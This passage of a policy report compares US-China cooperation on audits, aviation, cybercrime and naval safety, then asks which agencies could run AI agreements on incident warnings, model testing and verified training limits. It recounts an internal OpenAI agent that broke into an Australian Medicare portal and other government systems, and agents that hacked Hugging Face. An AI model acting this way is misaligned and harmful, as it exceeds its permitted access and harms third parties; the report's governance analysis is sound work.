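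For more than a decade, the PCAOB could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. According to The Accountant, Chinese law required companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country. State secrecy laws also limited foreigners' access to working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. A Chinese firm that followed these laws could therefore break the PCAOB's rules. According to the SEC, more than 50 jurisdictions met the PCAOB's inspection requirements, and only China and Hong Kong did not.

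The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed in December 2020, exposed Chinese companies to a US trading ban over the dispute. If the PCAOB finds that a foreign government is preventing complete inspections, the SEC identifies the companies that use the affected auditors. The original law required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares after identifying it three years in a row. The PCAOB still couldn't give orders to Chinese officials, but its findings could now lead to Chinese companies losing their American investors. It made its first finding against China in 2021, so bans could have begun in 2024 under the original law, as the law firm Davis Polk explained in *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022.

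On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's Finance Ministry, which supervises accounting firms, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which regulates the securities market. Under China's securities law, nobody may give foreigners documents about securities business without the consent of the CSRC and the other departments concerned. If only the ministry had signed, an audit firm could still have needed the CSRC's permission to show its files.

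China also had to change its rules. A 2009 regulation required Chinese regulators to do most of the work in any on-site inspection for a foreign authority. In February 2023 the CSRC, the Finance Ministry, and the state secrets and archives authorities issued a replacement without that requirement.

According to the PCAOB's fact sheet, the protocol lets the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. Inspectors may see complete working papers, keep the information they need, and interview anyone who worked on the audit. But the CSRC told the Chinese public that the Americans would get the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. Both descriptions can be true, because Chinese regulators could hand over the papers for audits the PCAOB had chosen. The two governments have not published the protocol, so outsiders can't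 check either description against it.

### What the inspectors found

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. China had never before allowed audit records to leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post. The PCAOB chose KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight of their audits. In December it withdrew its 2021 finding against China.

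That decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits. The law firm Vedder Price noted that inspectors had already identified numerous deficiencies. Reports published in May 2023 described serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits.

The PCAOB then used its access to punish firms. In November 2023 it announced settlements with three firms in China and Hong Kong (SEC chair Gary Gensler, *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*, 2023). In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner and fined them $75,000, partly over their work for Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that had faked sales (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

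Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). She was praising a law that had strengthened her own organisation, but the timing supports her claim. Arrangements from the 2010s had not produced complete access, and China agreed to it while the three-year count was running.

China may also have limited which audits the Americans could inspect. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Once a company has left, the PCAOB has no reason to inspect its audits. The remaining companies may have been those whose files worried Beijing less.

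The protocol was still working in October 2026. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice finance minister in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland since the protocol took effect. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

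Political support for the arrangement is less certain in Washington. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports rising scrutiny of the agreement, and the SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's budget for the year by 9.4%. The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets* reports that in July two Republican lawmakers urged the SEC to keep companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies off American exchanges, citing the 2020 delisting law as one of the powers the SEC could use. If Chinese companies lose their listings even when their auditors cooperate, Beijing has less reason to let inspectors in.

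### Two approvals for one aircraft

A regulator must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The US regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and China's is the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). A 2005 agreement between the two governments makes these agencies its "executive agents", according to the text published by the FAA. Both already had engineers who could examine aircraft and the legal power to ground them, so the agreement didn't have to create that expertise or power.

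The two regulators still took 12 years to settle how to carry out the agreement. They signed detailed procedures in October 2017, according to AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification*. The regulator in the maker's country examines the design first and can then apply to the other for "validation". The second regulator decides how much of the work to recheck and, if satisfied, gives its own approval. Boeing therefore needs the CAAC's approval but does not have to repeat every test in China.

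The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* lists subjects on which the American regulator wants more experience with its Chinese counterpart, and the FAA uses the list to decide how deeply to examine a Chinese product. The regulators can reduce these checks one subject at a time as trust grows. Recognition is still limited. China's C919 airliner began carrying passengers in 2023 with Chinese approval but no American certificate.

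Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, tested the arrangement. The first was off Indonesia, and the second was in Ethiopia less than five months later, on 10 March 2019. The CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the model on 11 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, continued to call it airworthy and did not ground it until 13 March.

The FAA let the modified aircraft fly again in November 2020. The CAAC did not approve the modifications until December 2021, almost a year after Europe's regulator, and regular passenger flights in China resumed in January 2023. Chinese officials gave safety reasons, including the need to fully understand the accidents. The delay coincided with a trade conflict in which Boeing orders were valuable to Beijing, and the pandemic had reduced the need for aircraft. We cannot tell from the dates alone how much each of these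 factors mattered.

China's first decision, to ground the aircraft, looks better in hindsight. In October 2019, an international panel that included CAAC experts reported that the FAA had not known enough about the automatic system involved in both crashes when it certified the aircraft. If China's regulator had been required to follow American decisions, the aircraft would have kept flying in China for two more days. Without its own engineers, the regulator would also have found it harder to judge the repairs.

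The agreement lets each regulator use the other's work but leaves each responsible for safety in its own country, so neither broke it by disagreeing. A similar arrangement for AI could let Chinese officials accept part of an American test report and still keep the model off the Chinese market. Each country would need a body that could both understand the report and block a release, and neither has one for dangerous abilities in frontier models.

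### The cybercrime dialogue

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and they set up a ministerial dialogue to review the answers.

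Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson led the American side of the first high-level US-China dialogue on cybercrime. Guo Shengkun, a state councillor and the minister of public security, led the Chinese side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). These officials ran police forces and prosecution services and could direct an investigation into criminal hackers.

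They had less control over the hacking that had caused the dispute. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into American companies. USITO's *US and China Hold Cyber Dialogue*, from an American technology industry group, lists the police, the CAC and a Party commission on legal affairs in Guo's delegation. It also mentions unnamed departments, which may have included the army or the Ministry of State Security. Even if the army did attend, Guo's ministry could not give it orders.

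At first, the dialogue had specific tasks. In December 2015 the two sides agreed to draft guidelines for requests, hold a tabletop exercise (a rehearsal on paper) and set up a hotline. Xinhua's *China, US to jointly fight cyber crime* (2016) shows that Guo's American partners at the second meeting, in Beijing in June 2016, were an under secretary and a deputy assistant attorney general. The ministers met again that December and launched the hotline, more than 14 months after the presidents' promise. According to CyberScoop, they also agreed to share "indicators of compromise", the technical traces a hacker leaves in a network. China's State Council quoted Guo as saying the dialogue had brought "tangible results".

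Evidence on whether the hacking fell came mainly from private security companies. In June 2016 the American company FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It found that break-ins had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Another company, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the promise.

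Supporters of the agreement could cite the low number of break-ins detected after September 2015 as evidence that it worked. FireEye gave more weight to other causes, including the 2014 charges, American threats of sanctions, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the army. Some analysts suspected that hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose staff were better at avoiding detection. A security company counts only the break-ins it detects, so fewer cases could mean less theft or more skilful thieves. The presidents had not created a joint way to count cases or decide who was responsible.

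The dialogue never formally ended. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced it with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met in October and repeated the 2015 commitments. The two governments did not announce a second session. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was breaking the 2015 promise, though he credited the promise with an earlier fall in hacking. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

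Before Xi's visit, the White House had let it be known that it was preparing sanctions, and this threat helped produce the 2015 promise. But no law required anyone to check China's conduct afterwards or imposed sanctions if it got worse. The president had to make a new decision about each response, while also considering trade and North Korea.

### Warships and aircraft at sea

The US and Chinese defence ministries are responsible for the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which US Defense Secretary William Cohen and China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, signed in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The ministries are the only parties and settle disagreements by consulting each other, according to the agreement's text (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998). Either can leave with three months' notice.

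The agreement provides for annual meetings and working groups at which officers discuss safety. In 2014 the two ministries added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which they later supplemented. These rules made the meetings more useful because officers could compare a particular encounter with an agreed standard. There was still no independent investigator, and each side could blame the other's pilot.

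The agreement did not prevent the most serious incident of its early years. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days until diplomats negotiated their release. That September, after the crisis had ended, the militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that could help them prevent another collision.

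On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the meetings altogether. China's Foreign Ministry announced the decision, although the ministry isn't a party to the agreement. It also cancelled other military talks and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate change. China never gave the three months' notice required to end the agreement, so it remained legally in force without the meetings, which were its main activity.

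Officers met again in Hawaii in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military contacts. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The lack of meetings can't fully explain the increase, because the count began almost a year before the meetings were suspended. American officials saw fewer risky interceptions after the presidents met, even before the officers resumed their meetings. The decline was probably due more to instructions from the top than to the officers' discussions.

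The meetings have continued under Trump. Global Times (2026) reports a working group meeting in Hawaii in May and another, together with the annual meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed the rules and chose topics for 2027.

Clear responsibility for the meetings made them easier to restart, because nobody had to decide again who should attend, but a political decision could still stop them. China's defence ministry also had less complete responsibility than the signatures suggest. It deals with foreign militaries but does not command China's forces, which answer to Xi's Central Military Commission. Even if Chinese naval officers agree on safe distances, their leaders may want risky flights to send the United States a message.

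### Checkable results and meetings

The table compares the four arrangements. Its third column covers what outsiders can check and leaves out officials' statements about progress.

| Arrangement | Bodies in charge and their powers | What outsiders can check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit protocol, 2022 | PCAOB and SEC, under American securities law; Finance Ministry and CSRC, under Chinese accounting and securities law | Inspection reports, fines, bars on firms | Inspections continue |
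| Aviation agreement, 2005 | FAA and CAAC, which license aircraft in their own countries | Certificates and safety orders | In force, with limited recognition |
| Cyber commitments, 2015 | Justice and Homeland Security; Public Security Ministry, with police powers | Meetings; criminal charges by one side | No dialogue announced since 2017 |
| Maritime agreement, 1998 | The two defence ministries, with no independent inspectors | Meetings; some encounters filmed at sea | Meetings continue after the 2022–2024 break |

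High rank does not explain the difference. Cabinet ministers led the cyber dialogue, while a nonprofit board and two aviation regulators did most of the work that outsiders can check. Having a single Chinese lead doesn't explain it either, since one Chinese ministry ran the cyber dialogue and two Chinese bodies signed the audit protocol.

Audit firms need to keep their registration and aircraft manufacturers need permission to sell, so the auditing and aviation agencies can demand evidence before giving approval. They decide on each firm or aircraft separately. The cyber and maritime arrangements covered governments' own conduct, and governments did not have to submit evidence and wait for approval before starting an operation.

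Events in August 2022 suggest that the consequences of refusing also matter. China cancelled the maritime meetings on 5 August and signed the audit protocol on 26 August, during the same dispute over Taiwan and under the same leader. Cancelling the meetings let China show anger with little immediate harm to itself. Refusing the inspectors would have brought many Chinese companies closer to losing their American listings. Both arrangements had clear owners, so ownership can't explain why China treated them differently.

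Four cases cannot separate the effect of good design from that of an easier subject. Auditing and aviation are commercial subjects from which both countries gain, while hacking and military surveillance directly concern their rivalry. But before 2022 auditing was also a dispute about sovereignty and state secrets, and more than a decade of talks had failed to give US inspectors complete access. The subject was no easier when China signed, but by then US law threatened Chinese companies with delisting if China continued to refuse.

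## Who would carry out an AI agreement, task by task?

The audit protocol worked partly because American law already gave inspectors power over the firms they wanted to inspect. No such law covers frontier models. Officials' powers under an AI agreement would therefore depend on its legal form and on statutes that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

### What an American president can promise

A president can make a promise to another country in four ways.

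| Form | Who must approve it | Example involving China |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement, 1985 |
| Executive agreement | The president, or a department acting within its powers | Maritime agreement, 1998 |
| Political commitment | The president | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 |

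Of the four forms, only a political commitment does not bind the United States under international law. The incident channel of September 2026 and the "joint guardrails" of November appear to be political commitments, because neither government has published a text in binding language. Bessent could not turn them into a binding agreement on his own, because a department must consult the State Department before signing one.

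Even a binding agreement may leave companies free to ignore it. Police in Texas arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder and did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. It accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling. But it held that the treaties behind that duty did not change American law by themselves, and that the president could not change it without Congress.

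If Trump signed a treaty that required developers to submit their models for testing, a developer could probably refuse until Congress passed a law to implement it. Officials need a new law to order a company to do something that existing law does not cover, to create a crime, or to spend money that Congress has not provided. They usually don't need one to answer a call from Beijing or to compare published test methods.

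*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows that an implementing act can also fail to cover a case its wording seems to include. Bond put toxic chemicals on the car door and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the chemical weapons treaty. All nine justices rejected the charge, and the majority held that Congress had not clearly intended the act to cover a local assault.

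The Court left open how far a treaty can extend the powers of Congress. That question matters less for AI, because Congress can already regulate companies that sell across state lines. But an AI statute would need a precise definition of the models and incidents it covers. Agencies that stretch an older statute also risk losing in court, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

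### How China approves a treaty and applies it

China's constitution and a December 1990 law on concluding treaties set out its procedure. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, must ratify "treaties and important agreements". These include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council approves many less important agreements. A ministry can sign an agreement on matters within its own powers, but it must ask the State Council first if the text affects another ministry's work.

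More detailed State Council rules, which took effect in January 2023, cover how ministries consult each other, involve the Foreign Ministry and submit a text for approval. An incident channel between two cyber offices might need only the State Council's consent, but a ceiling on training would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. In either case, the Party's leaders would settle the matter before the formal decision.

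China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty automatically becomes domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority on particular subjects, such as civil court procedure. When a treaty creates duties for companies, the government normally writes them into a law or regulation, as it did for chemicals in 1995. A ministry acting alone can impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, so Beijing would need a State Council regulation or a law to threaten an AI developer with a serious penalty. It could still issue a regulation much faster than Congress could pass a law.

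### Agreement A: a real accident

Agreement A, the duty to warn, is easiest to examine through an accident in June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

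OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The team found it while reviewing past runs of the company's agents, after other agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

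| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | About 55 | Closer monitoring of agents by the company |
| From the discovery to the email | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A contact point with staff on duty day and night |

A channel between governments can remove only the delays that follow a discovery. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for the first 55 days, so the two governments could not have passed on a warning during that time. Even with a 72-hour reporting deadline and an instant channel, the prime minister's office would have waited about 58 days, compared with the actual 93.

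OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian and OpenAI's statement, reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems and that Services Australia waited until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Both the company and the agency were slow, even though the United States and Australia are close allies.

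### Suppose the portal had been Chinese

In this hypothetical, the agent had entered a statistics portal of China's health insurance administration. No government has said who would do what in such a case, so the assignments that follow are inferred from each body's current powers.

Nobody in Washington would have known about the breach in June. The NSA might have noticed unusual traffic to a Chinese server, but it would have had little reason to look for the cause at OpenAI. OpenAI knew from 12 August, and no general federal law required it to tell anyone. California's SB 53 covers loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury, so this breach would probably not have counted. The wider definition that GCSP describes includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which would have covered it.

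If OpenAI had decided to report the incident, CISA would have been a sensible agency to call because it already takes reports of cyber incidents. CAISI could have judged whether the model was likely to do the same thing again, if OpenAI shared the records of the run. The NSA could have judged whether the intrusion would look like American espionage. Both agencies would have depended on the company's goodwill. Prosecutors can demand records when they suspect a crime, and American computer crime law can cover break-ins to foreign machines, but a criminal inquiry is a slow and hostile way to learn what an agent did.

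The NSA would also have had a conflict of interest. A warning to Beijing would have told Chinese officials about a security flaw in one of their government's servers, and an agency that spies on China might have preferred to leave that flaw unfixed. If the NSA alone decided which incidents were serious, Beijing could reasonably suspect that it would be told only about flaws that American intelligence couldn't use. Someone else, probably in the White House, would need to make the final decision on whether to warn Beijing.

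The only known political channel is between Bessent and He Lifeng, and it would work for messages that can wait overnight. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is a better model. It has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow around the clock since 1988. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the center's link for serious cyber incidents too, alongside a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin and contacts between technical response teams. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning but denied any interference.

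In Beijing, CNCERT could have used the technical details to find and close the security hole. Once the health administration knew of the breach, the CAC's rules would have required it to report the breach to higher authorities within hours. The police could have opened an investigation. Neither He Lifeng nor CNCERT could have ordered the Ministry of State Security or the army not to respond, so a message about a possible attack would also have had to reach Xi's office. A warning received by trade officials might take time to get there.

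The incident would have been more dangerous if Chinese defenders had noticed the intrusion on 18 June. They would have seen an American computer run commands on a government server, list its files and leave a small test file, which is often what the first stage of an espionage operation looks like. Washington would have denied responsibility because it did not know that an American agent had done it.

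A duty to answer Beijing's questions would have been more useful than a duty to warn, which would not have helped because Washington had nothing to warn about. Beijing could have sent the time of the intrusion and the addresses involved, and American officials could have asked the main developers to search their logs. The officials would need no new power to do this if the companies cooperated. The two countries have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001, but requests under it are for criminal cases and can take months.

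### The same accident in reverse

If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American health data portal, the company might have had no clear duty to report the incident, because the CAC's incident rules mainly concern harm to an operator's own networks and data. The CAC could still summon the company's managers and demand an explanation. It would be much harder for a Chinese developer to refuse that demand than for OpenAI to refuse a request from CISA. The AI legislation the NDRC has announced might add an explicit duty to report such incidents.

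A Chinese rule from 2021 could delay a warning. It forbids anyone to share information about undisclosed flaws in network products with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If the agent had used an unknown flaw in commercial software, a Chinese company could tell the software's maker but might break the rule by telling CISA. Beijing would need to exempt the incident channel or let CNCERT send all such warnings.

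US agencies would have had clearer powers to act on the warning. CISA could have ordered the health department to close the security hole. The FBI could have investigated, and the NSA could have checked China's explanation against its own intelligence. Treasury officials would only have had to pass the message on, but they would have needed to know whom to call at night.

Models with published weights are a harder case. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the channel as a way to report a serious incident involving a government's own models. If somebody in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and an agent running on it attacks an American hospital, the Chinese developer has no log of the run. China could warn that the model tends to behave this way, but it could not say who was running it. The two governments have not said whether such a model would still count as China's.

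The table shows what each body could do today for agreement A. "Existing" means a current rule or arrangement covers the task, even if nobody has assigned it. "Stretched" means officials would have to rely on a rule written for something else, and "none" means they would need a new rule. The assignments are this report's own analysis.

| Task in agreement A | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
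| Negotiate and interpret | Treasury and State: existing | He Lifeng's team and the Foreign Ministry: existing |
| Judge the model | CAISI and NSA: existing, if the developer cooperates | CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory: existing, if the developer cooperates |
| Collect reports | CISA, voluntarily: existing. A general duty to report: none | CAC: stretched from cyber incident rules |
| Order a company to act | BIS: stretched | CAC: existing for public services, stretched for internal agents |
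| Check the other side | Intelligence agencies: existing | State Security: existing |
| Send and receive alerts | State or CISA: existing | CNCERT for technical details, Foreign Ministry for messages: existing |
| Respond to a concealed incident | President: existing | Top leaders: existing |

### Agreement B: setting a threshold in secret

Agreement B, the duty to test before release, needs a shared danger threshold, but the American cyber threshold is classified. An executive order created this arrangement, so the president could declassify the threshold on his own. He has less freedom with nuclear tests because a statute makes them secret, so American officials could not simply hand the test questions to China.

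The governments could instead agree in public on which models need a test and leave the pass mark to each side. For example, a developer would have to submit a model if its training reached 10²⁶ operations. American and Chinese testers would then each apply their own threshold. NIST and TC260 would be well suited to write the public part, since both already write technical guidance. But neither government would know how strict the other was, so B would no longer have a fully shared danger threshold.

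The United States already has the testers for B, but no law requires developers to submit their models. An act of Congress would close this gap, but another export control letter would not. One candidate is the Great American AI Act, the draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that GCSP cites for its computation threshold.

China has the opposite problem, because the CAC can block a service but does not have to test it for dangerous abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which calls for testing for extreme risks before release, could supply the content of a new filing standard. It is less clear whether the CAC could stop a company from publishing a model's weights without offering a service. The draft export controls might cover this if officials treat publication as an export.

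### What the testers could tell each other

Bessent has proposed an exchange of best practices for testing, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Deciding what is sensitive is hard, because even a pass-or-fail result can reveal a secret.

Suppose American testers score models from 0 to 100 on hacking and keep their threshold of 60 secret. Chinese testers build a similar test and give four released American models scores of 40, 55, 62 and 75. If Washington reports that the two lowest-scoring models fell below its threshold and the other two exceeded it, Beijing can work out that the threshold lies between 55 and 62. Each further report could narrow the range. A real Chinese test would match the American one only roughly, but a rough estimate may be enough to show which attacks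 American agencies worry about.

A certificate would reveal less, stating only that the government had tested a model before release and that the developer had met any conditions. All four models in the example would receive the same certificate, so Beijing would learn nothing about the threshold. Beijing would also have to take the American test on trust.

Testers could build some of that trust by working on a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test it on the same published questions, then compare scores, software settings and the number of attempts they allowed the model. If one team got far better results, both would learn something about how to test. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model or a classified question. Officials could start this without a new law, as long as they avoided institutes under American trade restrictions or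 got any licence they needed.

Secret work can also produce methods that governments can share. Asia Society reports that the NNSA and Anthropic jointly developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests. It says other American developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Chinese developers could use a description of the method without seeing the weapon information behind it. American officials would still have to consider whether the description would help someone evade the classifiers.

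Sharing a company's own results raises another legal problem, because federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. CAISI would need the developer's consent, or a clause in a statute, before it gave Chinese testers a detailed report on an American model. The proposed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a compromise in which international testers could give governments a summary of the results, but no government would get access to a model from another country unless the model's owner agreed.

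| Task in agreement B | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | NIST for public tests: existing. NSA for secret ones: existing, cyber only | TC260: existing |
| Test models | CAISI, NSA, NNSA: existing, if developers agree | CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the CAC: stretched |
| Get unreleased models | None; the Defense Production Act reaches records, not models | CAC: existing for public services, none for internal models |
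| Delay a release | BIS: stretched, and aimed at foreigners | CAC: existing for services, stretched for new grounds and published weights |
| Exchange evidence | CAISI: existing for public methods; company results need consent | CnAISDA's members: existing for public methods; sensitive results need state approval |
| Warn about a released model | State or CISA: existing | CNCERT or the Foreign Ministry: existing |
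| Respond to an untested release | President: existing | Top leaders: existing |

### Agreement C: what verification proposals take for granted

Agreement C sets a verified limit on training. The most detailed draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than developers used to train some models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

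The draft's 16-chip threshold is based on how long training would take. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to break the ban. This protection weakens as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. The draft also restricts research for this reason.

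Under Article IX, each government "creates or empowers a domestic agency" to carry out the research restrictions. The agency would stay in contact with researchers, punish forbidden work and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Governments would have to change their laws where necessary. The draft does not name these agencies, though its commentary cites the US Energy Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration as precedents for keeping in touch with researchers and handling secrets.

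Other proposals also assume a capable national government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that national regulators review training runs and that an international agency check the regulators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines devices on or near the chips with methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower protection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a government that made verification tools a priority could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years.

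That estimate seems plausible for cameras, records and visits, but it leaves out the time needed for legislation, which accounted for much of the American delay with chemical inspections. These researchers have worked out what an inspector should look at in far more detail than who could give the inspector access. That is reasonable, since they mostly ask whether verification is technically possible, but a government that adopted their plans would have to do the legal work itself.

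### Counting the chips

MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to submit a register of chips, with locations and serial numbers, and requires an update every 90 days. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, is unsure about centres with 1,000, and expects great difficulty below 100. The smaller the cluster, the more a government would depend on sales records and on powers to question its own companies.

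In the United States, BIS knows about licensed exports but has no regular record of chips that stay in the country. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to collect some of the missing information, but they would have to follow the procedure carefully. In early 2024 the Energy Department's statistics office ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure. The miners sued, a federal judge in Texas stopped the survey, and the office agreed to destroy the data it had received.

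In China, the NDRC and its local offices review the expected energy use of large construction projects, and MIIT oversees data centres. These records would be a good start. But some Chinese companies have reportedly obtained American chips in breach of export controls. A register with serial numbers would show Washington which chips had reached China and might reveal who had supplied them. These companies would have a strong reason to leave those chips out unless the United States promised not to punish anyone for declaring them.

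### Letting inspectors in

No American agency has a general right to inspect data centres. The closest model is the 1998 chemical weapons act, which lets officials get a warrant when a company refuses a routine visit. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. A Chinese inspector who saw controlled technology in an American data centre might count as receiving an export, so BIS might need to license the visit, which it has the power to do. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency could supply escorts who have worked with foreign inspectors, but they would need help from people who understand data centres.

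Surprise inspections would be harder to carry out. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, and inspectors must get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. When the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the site's owner resists. If it attached the same condition to an AI treaty, an American judge would have to find that Chinese claims about a hidden training run gave probable cause for a search.

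A larger obstacle is the draft's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. MIRI may have judged that neither power would accept less than a veto, and each would still have its own intelligence agencies. But the inspections would be weakest when a government is hiding something, which is when they are meant to be used.

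China could use MIIT's long experience with chemical inspectors, and its police can already enter data centres, but neither MIIT nor the police have authority over military sites. The draft allows less intrusive methods for sensitive facilities in both countries, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access, so a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to call a facility sensitive.

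### Changing the limit and punishing a breach

An international limit on training would need frequent revision. MIRI's draft would let the head of an international technical body lower the limit immediately, for up to 30 days. American courts might not enforce such a change. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions governments made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did not automatically become American law if they were made after the United States ratified the treaty. Congress could instead tell an American agency to adopt each new limit as a regulation, with an emergency procedure for urgent cases.

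The draft would also require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before a company started a monitored training run. A Chinese official could then stop an American company from training a model that American law allowed. Congress would probably resist this, and a company could challenge it as an unconstitutional transfer of power to a foreign government. An American agency could instead issue the formal refusal after hearing the Chinese objection, but the agency would then be free to disagree and let the run go ahead.

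Both countries would need new rules to impose penalties. American officials cannot fine a company for a training run that no law forbids. If the government seized chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation. MIRI's draft avoids some of that cost by letting owners keep their chips and use them remotely. Beijing could act through a State Council regulation, and it already influences large data centres through permits and electricity supplies. The assignments in the table are again this report's own analysis.

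| Task in agreement C | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate and interpret the limit | State and Treasury: existing, with approval from the Senate or Congress | Foreign Ministry and NDRC: existing, with ratification by the Standing Committee |
| Test models to revise the limit | CAISI: existing, if developers agree | Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT: existing, if developers agree |
| Count chips and collect training records | BIS under the Defense Production Act: stretched | NDRC and MIIT: stretched from energy and data-centre rules |
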